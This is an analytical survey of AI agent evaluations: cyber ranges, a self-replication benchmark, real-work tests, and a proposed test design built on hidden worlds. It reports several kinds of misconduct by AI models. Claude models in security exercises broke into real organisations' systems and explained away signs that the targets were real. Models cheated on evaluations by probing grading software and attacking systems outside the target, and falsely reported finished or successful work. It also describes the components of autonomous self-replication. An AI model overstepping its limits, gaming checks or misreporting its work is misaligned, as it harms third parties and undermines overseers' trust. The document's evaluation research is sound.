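Of these evaluations, Zero Energy provides the best evidence that agents can discover and use facts nobody gave them. Its designers could not have described a solution in advance, so no model could have memorised one. The agents received only an objective. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The older models in Fang and Ke's experiments needed a scaffold to prompt them to experiment before acting.

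AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Luck also probably explains little of the agents' success in all twelve runs. An agent that solved the range 78% of the time would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But every run used the same network with the same hidden facts. AISI didn't change one condition and test the agents again, as Singh and colleagues did with their matched pairs, so the runs don't show how the agents would cope if a route they relied on were closed.

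The network was also lightly defended. Help Net Security reports that automated protection software ran on the machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. According to Mathur, the next version will test one starting position inside the network and another outside it. AISI ran all these tests offline, having tightened access after agents in an earlier test acted against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

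Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The simulated network has no defenders, so it is easier to attack than a well-run company, but its strong security may make it harder to attack than a badly run one.

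Another evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows how much results depend on the choice of test. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, where one model solved every completed run and the other solved none. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluations don't necessarily contradict each other, because "hardened" can describe very different systems and the two teams may have given the model different tools and budgets.

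### Testing the parts of replication

AISI's *RepliBench* takes a different approach to testing *autonomous replication*, in which an AI system would create copies of itself that could spread across the internet. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up), obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The agent attempts tasks for each ability separately, using simulated services instead of real ones where possible.

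The *RepliBench* paper describes 86 tasks in 20 families. It concludes that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly. The models did well with services that had clearly defined interfaces, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

The best model's pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, was above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on only 6.7% of attempts at a task has a pass@10 of 50% (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Pass@10 is therefore useful for detecting an ability that is beginning to appear, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent could rely on that ability in the middle of a longer plan.

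An agent would also do much of its sensing while carrying out a longer plan. In a complete task, an agent that obtained a machine too small for the model would have to notice this and get another one. When each component is tested separately, the tester sets up a suitable machine for the next component, so the agent never has to find out whether its previous step left it able to continue. Some individual tasks do hide facts from the agent, and a few include simulated people who respond to it. AISI acknowledges that success on every component would not guarantee success on the whole task.

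The published scores date from 2025. Agents have improved a lot on the cyber ranges since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do.

### Where the tests are weakest

| Test | Does it hide decisive facts? | Do discoveries change the next step? | Does the environment react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon suite | In some tasks | In some tasks | Rarely |
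| MirrorCode | Yes, how the program behaves | Yes | No |
| METR's eight challenges | Yes, in at least some | Yes, in at least some | Some require modelling an adversary |
| The Last Ones | Yes, the layout and weaknesses | Yes | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy | Yes, and nobody planted a route | Yes | Automated protection only |
| RepliBench | Within some components | Within components, not between them | A few simulated people respond |

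The best recent tests hide a lot of information from the agent and make its success depend on what it discovers, but they seldom include anyone who responds to its actions. METR found that agents did worse when they had to model an adversary, so the most impressive scores come from tests that largely avoid a known weakness. However, the models METR assessed were older than GPT-6 Astra, and the weakness may have shrunk since then.

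### Looking for the features that explain success

People who work with agents often notice that agents are far better at some tasks than at others that take a person equally long. A 2026 analysis of METR's data tested many explanations for this and found almost no support for any of them, including the common one that agents excel at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

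The author had GPT-5.4 enter the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and judge the task on about 25 features, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. They included whether the agent could easily check its score, whether it could easily undo mistakes, whether the task resembled what models see in training, and whether it required new ideas. The author then compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. If a model solved a task in 40% of its attempts and the predicted rate was 60%, the difference was −20 points. The author averaged these differences over two Anthropic models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

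Before running the full analysis, the author named three features as the most promising. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Only one of the other features, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

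The author still believes that agents are unusually strong at some kinds of task, and gives several reasons why the analysis may have missed the cause:

- All the tasks are software tasks that a program can grade, so they may not differ enough from one another.
- The author checked only a few of GPT-5.4's judgements, and some features had vague definitions.
- A yes-or-no answer is a crude description of something like the need for new ideas.
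- Runs in which a model cheated counted as failures, even if it could have solved the task honestly.
- The human times that determine the predictions are imperfect.
- Several causes may matter at once and be correlated with one another.

The result provides little evidence about sensing in particular, because no feature recorded whether the agent had to discover a fact that changed its next step. The closest features covered feedback, limits on checking and the consequences of mistakes. It also does not contradict the messiness result from 2025. Kwa and colleagues added up 16 factors, and a sum can reveal a pattern even when each factor's contribution is too small to detect alone. They also studied earlier models and included information seeking among their factors.

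Nobody can yet reliably predict from a task's description whether agents will find it unusually hard, so testers still need matched pairs to measure the effect of a hidden fact.

### What a low score can rule out

AI companies' safety policies often rest on evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. AISI offers RepliBench as support for this kind of argument. If replication requires several abilities and a model lacks one, the model probably can't replicate.

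The argument can fail in two ways. The agent may be able to carry out the dangerous act without the tested ability, by a route the testers didn't think of. On Zero Energy, agents found routes that nobody had planted. Or the model may have the ability but not have shown it, because the testers didn't fully elicit it.

AISI's own results include several examples of incomplete elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task in its suite of simpler cyber tasks, to keep scores comparable over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On the ranges, models had 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Claude Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond that. A later version of that model was the first to solve Cooling Tower. In RepliBench, some models identified their environment as a simulation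 and refused to continue, while others reported tasks as finished without doing anything.

AISI therefore describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Kwa and colleagues likewise call their results on METR's suite a reasonable lower bound. They spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting the software for each of two models and made at most minor changes for the others.

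A second objection is that many suites have become *saturated*, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving more than 80% of METR's time-horizon tasks. Its estimated 50% horizon was 12 hours, but the upper confidence limit was 60 hours because it failed too few tasks. A saturated suite can't support an argument from failure. The same model reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for one research-related threshold, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who judged that the model could not fully replace an entry-level colleague.

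Harder suites take a lot of work to build. One critic calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. The same critic expects that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models. New tests can also become outdated before anyone uses them. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used.

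Low scores are still some evidence of what an agent can't do, especially when the test is easier than the real task. If an agent with a large budget and no safeguards can't get through an undefended network, it is unlikely to get through the same network with defenders. Success on the undefended network is weaker evidence, because defenders might have stopped the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were therefore evidence of its limits, at least with the tools and budget it had, but they couldn't be used to predict how its successor would perform.

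The number of failures a tester has seen also matters. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. If the true rate is 5%, all ten attempts will fail about 60% of the time, so the tester will probably report a score of zero. At that same rate, someone who can make a hundred independent attempts will almost certainly see at least one succeed. Whether anyone can make a hundred attempts outside the test depends on how the environment reacts to the first few.

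## Evidence from agents at work and from accidents in testing

The tests described so far took place in environments built for testing, usually with at least one solution in mind. An agent at work can't assume that its task has a solution. The file it needs may not exist, a supplier may never answer, and a business may have no way of making money.

### Freelance projects with complete briefs

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects cover 23 categories of work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the brief and input files for a project. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, as a reasonable client would. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which at least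 two of the three people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, which is six projects. The Decoder reports the results from mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives those from November:

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
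| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% |

The work is real, but little of it requires finding out what the client wants. The professional who did each project also supplied its brief and files, to ensure that the material contained enough information to complete the project. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, joining a team or testing a client's live services, and they told the agents not to ask questions. An agent in this test therefore gets all its information about the client's wishes at the start, whereas a freelancer can send a draft and learn from the client's reaction.

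An agent still has to find out how its own work turned out. Playing a finished video is a sensing action, and the agents of 2025 evidently did too little such checking. About 18% of their deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to verify their work and fix mistakes, especially in fields like architecture and game development, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to inspect its output through screenshots, but it still scored only 2.1%. Better checking wouldn't have fixed everything, because the most common fault was poor quality, which affected 46% of deliverables.

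The rise to 41.3% therefore shows that agents have become much better at skilled work when they start with a complete brief. They do worse when they have to assemble the facts themselves. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which the information for a project is scattered across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. This isn't directly comparable with its 16.1% for freelance work, because AA-Briefcase defines success differently. Weaker models missed relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources.

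GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, includes a similar task about buying a snack company, with the facts spread over about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

### Research that stops at the first attempt

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%,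 but no model met the full standard on any task.

Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts in research tasks. This is a serious weakness, because a researcher should use the result of an experiment to decide whether to repeat it, fix the setup or drop the idea. An agent that writes up the result of its first attempt, whatever it is, is close to following a fixed plan. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, and an agent that overrates its first attempt has little reason to try again.

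In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It mistook the cause of these failures and presented them as a key finding about the models. A second run with a higher limit would have shown whether the limit or the models themselves caused the failures.

Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the system hadn't done. The most common errors were weak self-checking and writing a problem down instead of solving it. Similarly, some agents in the altered terminal tasks recognised a change but didn't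 revise their strategy. Extra time didn't help. GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours per problem, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly with an average of 19.5. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

Agents sometimes find the information they need in surroundings that nobody prepared for them. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on One Useful Thing, describes a user asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small programmable keyboard into a game console, a task for which the user knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six working games on the first try. No plan written beforehand could have contained those details. This is one user's anecdote, but it shows that at least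 one current model can do this kind of task.

### Agents that treated the real internet as a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth and analyses the original three in depth. In each incident, a model was doing a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

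The hidden fact was whether the systems the model could reach were real. A model that trusted its instructions would start by believing that they were simulated, and would have to give up that belief as contrary evidence accumulated. To see how much the evidence mattered, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, in some cases after editing what they had seen:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did | What happened in the reruns |
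|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation | Continued | It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | First that it was on a replica of the whole internet, later that the internet was real | Stopped when it realised | It usually continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Continued | It attacked much less often when given clues that the attack was unauthorised |

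Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model not revising a belief in response to what it observed. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier history. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but explained it away in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, because the model's interpretations favoured carrying on.

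It is less clear that Mythos 5 kept going because of its stated belief. In the reruns, clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it attacked about as readily as before. During the incident, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It therefore didn't need to find out which it was to pursue its assigned goal, but the difference mattered to the people whose systems it was attacking. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

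Before acting, the research model spent a lot of time testing whether the internet was real. Most of what it found suggested that it was, but the model concluded that it was not. Opus 4.7 recognized that the internet was real, but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and almost never checked.

The models were skilled, even in the runs where these failures occurred. They found their way around the real internet, which nobody had prepared for the exercise, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. When one approach failed, Mythos 5 found another, and it eventually reached a real company's database. A grader checking only whether an agent can adapt to unfamiliar surroundings would have been impressed. The same run can therefore show that an agent is good at discovering facts that help it reach its goal but bad at responding to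 facts that should make it stop.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the other three. The company believes none of the four would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026 with an agent named Luna as its manager. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

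SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI running the store, failed to schedule anyone for the opening day but then contacted its employees and got one to come in. This was a real recovery, because Luna acted on a problem in its own plan while there was still time to fix it.

Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) describes other recurring mistakes: Luna ordered too many candles and said on calls that it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell. An agent can't see a shelf, so it has to keep a record of its orders or ask someone to count the stock. The reports don't establish whether Luna failed to ask or lost track of the answer.

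An incident in August seems more clearly to be a memory failure. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A shop manager has to keep track of months of decisions. When a reporter visited in mid-September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

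Andon Labs later ran a shorter experiment with newer models. GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів* reports that three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to run them from 30 November 2026:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
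| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made about 63 changes to each business, including price tests to find out what customers would pay. It made nearly all the sales but lost more than twice as much as Astra. Profit over three days is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent looks for information and uses it. Andon Labs also warns that five businesses per model are too few to rank the models.

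### The limits and uses of uncontrolled evidence

No business in that experiment made a profit, but nobody gave a person the same money and the same 77 hours. We therefore can't tell from the losses alone whether a skilled shopkeeper would have made a profit or whether nobody could have.

Improvement over time is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. A later success by Luna might come from a new model rather than from anything Luna learned, because a founder quoted in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* plans to replace the underlying model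 whenever a better one appears.

The people who publish such stories also choose which ones to tell. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. Either a success or an amusing blunder would market the company better than an uneventful week. Selection can also make agents look worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Developers can also miss incidents in their own records, as Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search, though a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

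It is also unclear how much human help Luna has had. Andon Labs signed its lease, helped with permits and steps in when needed, but nobody has published a full list of what the company's staff did. Help was better documented for the 15 businesses, where GPT-6.2 Astra asked people for help 21 times and Gemini 4 Neon never did. Asking can be a good sensing action, so an agent that asks less isn't necessarily more capable. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, advertised guaranteed 24-hour delivery of video greetings before it had hired an actor to record them.

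Despite these faults, uncontrolled evidence can reveal situations that no tester thought to create. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of what Mythos 5 would do in one. A manager may also take months to forget its own policy, far longer than any of the experiments lasted.

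An accident can also be the basis for an experiment. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran other models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The simulation allows a comparison between models, which the original incident did not, but it lacks the real surroundings that made the incident important. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test but not in the original incident.

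## Designing a test that a fixed plan cannot pass

In the strict sense of Can, an agent is able to reach a goal if there is one way of acting that it knows will work in every world it considers possible. A tester can't read a learned agent's way of acting, but can keep the agent fixed, change the world and count how often it still succeeds:

1. Fix the agent. Its model, scaffold, instructions, tools and computing budget no longer change, and it remembers nothing from one run to the next.
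2. Draw a hidden world that the agent hasn't seen, at random from a stated collection.
3. Run the agent, and take everything it senses from the world drawn.
4. Grade the result, draw a new world and repeat. The score is the share of worlds in which the agent succeeds.

All sensing results in a test should come from one world because, as in the tree problem, a real agent chops only one tree. This is easy in a simulation with a single underlying state. It is harder when a language model improvises a simulated colleague's replies, because they may contradict each other.

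Small artificial problems, such as the tiger problem, already draw their worlds at random from a stated collection. Realistic benchmarks usually have a fixed list of tasks, so for them this is still mostly a proposal. Researchers have used many of the other elements described below, but usually one or two at a time.

### Three faults on a network

Suppose a booking service on a small simulated network is down. It depends on three components, each of which has two settings and may be in the wrong one. These three yes-or-no faults give 2³ = 8 equally likely worlds. The agent has three kinds of command:

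- *Check* shows whether a component's setting is wrong.
- *Switch* changes a component to its other setting.
- *Restart* brings the service back if all three settings are right. The agent can use it only once.

An agent that checks each component, switches the wrong ones and then restarts the service will succeed in all eight worlds, in at most seven actions. A *blind script* is a fixed plan made up of these commands, a way of acting that the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls "open-loop". A blind script changes the same set of components in every world before it restarts the service. If it changes components 1 and 3, it succeeds only in the world where exactly those two were wrong. Each possible set is right in only one world, so no blind script succeeds in more than one of the eight.

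Small changes to the rules would let a fixed plan pass. If a command repaired a faulty component and left a sound one alone, a script could repair all three and restart, like the plan of dunking both packages. Unlimited restarts would also let a script pass if the service kept running once it had started. The script could restart, switch components 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1, and restart after every switch, which would try all eight combinations. Before running any agent, a tester should therefore look for a fixed plan that solves every world. The AGNI pipeline checks that one old solution fails in the altered environment, but another fixed plan might still work in both.

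A fixed script can also score well if faults are rare. When each of the three components has only a 10% chance of being wrong, a script that just restarts the service succeeds in 0.9³ = 72.9% of worlds. Realistic fault frequencies help predict how an agent will do at work, but they make a high score weak evidence that the agent checked for faults.

### Why several attempts can mislead

A tester might give the agent eight attempts in each world, reset the network after each one without changing the faults, and count the world as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent could then solve every world by running eight different blind scripts, one per attempt. An agent that guesses independently each time would solve 1 − (7/8)⁸ = 65.6% of worlds on average without checking anything.

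A score that counts any success in eight attempts shows that each world has some plan that works, but ability requires a single plan that works in all the worlds, as in the example of the safe. The score is still the right measure of what someone could do if they really had eight attempts and could recognise a success.

A stricter measure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) reports it for 12 models playing Chinese chess from 119 endgame positions in which they could force a win. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, won 22.1% of its games. It won at least one of three games from 38.7% of the positions, but all three from only 5.9%. Reporting only the 38.7% would greatly overstate the model's reliability.

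### Finding out why an agent fails

An agent that restores the service in only a few worlds may not have checked the components, may have misunderstood the checks, or may be unable to work the switches. The tester can separate these explanations by running the same agent in the same worlds with one thing changed.

With *sensing disabled*, the agent has the same commands but the checks return nothing. Its score then shows how much it can achieve from background knowledge and luck. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Run, Read Back, Refine*, used this condition with an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. The agent could always look up documentation and run its code, but they varied what it saw afterwards:

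| What the agent saw after running its code | Tasks solved | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 16.6 |
| Whether the code ran successfully | 71.9% | 43.2 |
| The full result | 76.5% | 25.6 |

Seeing the full result therefore added 7.7 percentage points. The paper emphasises a difference of 56.8 points, but that compares the full system with a model that has no tools, so it includes the benefit of reading the documentation. On most of these tasks, the agent could write a working script without seeing what any of its code did. A high score on the full benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an agent can act on what it discovers.

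Disabling sensing can easily change other parts of a test too. Chai and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the models saw the board only at the start and then had to track it from the moves. The average share of games won fell from 4.15% to 1.82%, but this version also had different instructions. Chai and colleagues then kept the instructions the same and removed only the updated boards and related commands, using positions that the two best models had previously won. GPT-5.5 won 38.1% of these games, compared with 39.7% with everything available and 9.5% in the original restricted version. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 41.7%, compared with 48.3% and 20.0%. For these two models, most of the drop in the original restricted version came from changes other than not seeing the board.

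With the *hidden fact disclosed*, the agent learns at the start which components are wrong. Any improvement over the ordinary test shows how much the agent loses by having to find and recognise the fact itself. Singh and colleagues used this condition in the terminal tasks, where it closed most of the gap. An agent that still fails has trouble acting on the fact. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) found large differences between models revising texts, even when they received equally correct and complete feedback on their errors. It distinguishes between seeing an error, turning the feedback into an effective change and reliably finishing the job.

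With a *full contingent plan supplied*, the agent's instructions state what to check and what to do in each case, but the agent still has to do its own sensing. For the network, the plan is "Check each component, switch it if it is wrong, and restart once you have dealt with all three." If the agent scores better than in the ordinary test, that suggests it had trouble thinking of the plan. A poor score even with the plan suggests that it can't follow one or can't interpret the checks. Some benchmarks already put parts of a contingent plan in their instructions. Supplying the whole plan as a separate comparison is a proposal, and it suits only harmless tasks, because for a hazardous task the tester would have to write out the hazardous plan.

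These are the scores that four idealised agents would get on the network:

| Agent | Ordinary test | Sensing disabled | Faults disclosed | Plan supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the components and uses the results | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Never thinks of checking, but follows instructions | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Can't interpret the checks, so it guesses | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |
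| Can't work the switches | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Three of these agents get the same score on the ordinary test, but for different reasons. The agent that can't work the switches still succeeds in the one world where nothing is wrong. Real agents' scores will be less tidy, since they may forget to check in some worlds and misread the result in others.

### Worlds in which the agent should stop

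Suppose the tester adds a world in which someone has cut the cable to component 2. A check shows no connection, and no command can mend the cable. The agent should leave the service alone and report the problem. In such a world, the tester must give the agent some way to discover that the task is impossible. An agent chopping at a steel lamp post has no way to discover this, so it would be unfair to fail it for carrying on. The instructions should also say that reporting a problem is an acceptable result.

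*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

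In about 63% of the pairs, the agent can see the reason to stop in its instructions or its list of tools. In the rest, the agent has to discover the reason while it works, which makes them closer to the cut cable example. In 74% of the failures on these remaining pairs, the agent went ahead after seeing the decisive tool result.

When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A tester should therefore check the order of an agent's actions as well as its final message. On the network, an agent that uses its only restart before reporting the cut cable has failed, however good its report is.

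*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that agents recognised unsolvable planning tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), but wrongly reported that no plan existed in just one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Testers need several kinds of unsolvable world, because in one of the study's two settings, 13 of the 22 correct reports of unsolvability came from a single task in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. They should also report the results for unsolvable worlds separately. If only one world in twenty is unsolvable, an agent that never stops can still score 95% overall. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) measures failure to stop separately, as the "false continue rate".

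### Grading the result without rewarding cheating

The grader should verify from the network's final state that the service is running, its data are intact and nothing outside the task has changed. It should not require the agent to use the check commands, because the agent might find the faults by reading an old log or noticing which machines are silent. A lucky guess will pass in some worlds, but testing the agent in many worlds reduces the effect of luck more than prescribing a method does.

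An agent's own account cannot replace a check of the final state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps whose database records what happened. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures included a false report of success. Language models that judged the runs were also unreliable, because they treated long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success.

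Grading by result makes cheating more attractive. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to reach the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task. Common methods were searching the internet for a solution, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The study covered five models with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads the transcripts and uses a language model to monitor every action, though it warns that this may miss some cases.

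It can be hard to separate cheating from resourceful sensing. Suppose an agent on the network finds the simulator's configuration file, which lists the faults. A good engineer would read configuration files on a real network, but this file exists only because the network is a simulation. The tester should decide before the test which systems are part of the task, say so in the instructions, and keep files like this one out of reach. If an agent cheats anyway, counting the run as a success would overstate its ability, and counting it as a failure might understate it. It is better to report such runs separately, close the loophole and retest the agent in new worlds.

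### Opponents that respond

The network's settings change only when the agent changes them. A tester could make the test harder by adding an opponent that sometimes reverses one of the agent's switches. The agent would then have to check again before restarting instead of relying on its earlier results.

Chai and colleagues had a strong chess program defend against the model, and they counted only wins, with no credit for good moves along the way. When models could always see the board, they opened with the program's preferred first move in 26.1% of games. They won only 13.9% of those games. Models could also try out moves on a copy of the board, but they had to supply the opponent's replies. The program's actual reply differed from the one the model supplied in 49.3% of the cases that could be compared.

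A fixed plan can still beat an opponent that responds to each move. If the program always gives the same reply in the same position, some list of moves will beat it every time, and a model could have memorised that list. Varying the opponent's style or strength between games would prevent this. Both chess players also see the whole board, so the results concern an agent's ability to respond rather than to find hidden facts. Tests that combine hidden facts with a capable opponent would be closer to the situations in which METR found agents weakest.

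### New worlds and fair budgets

A model may have seen a published test in training. Random faults prevent it from memorising which components are wrong, but it can still memorise the routine of checking, switching and restarting. This is a real ability if the routine works in new worlds. Testers can use a program to generate networks with different commands, more components and checks that reveal faults less directly, to find out how far the ability extends.

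*Alien Biology*, a proposal its author has not yet tested, takes this idea much further. A program would generate imaginary organisms with their own chemistry, and an agent would have to experiment on them to complete tasks such as curing a disease. The agent could not learn how a particular organism works from its training data. The tester could also adjust the number of parts, how strongly they interact and how much the agent is told in advance, which is difficult with tasks taken from real life. Generating simpler tasks is already practical. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built a program that produces new pairs on demand. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 of them as well designed.

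Before settling on a final setup, testers also have to get the best performance they can from the agent. They can try different prompts, tools and training on a set of practice worlds, but they must then draw new worlds for the test, because the scaffold may contain hints that work only in the practice worlds. Singh and colleagues took a similar precaution when they trained models, using 100 separate tasks to choose which version of each model to test.

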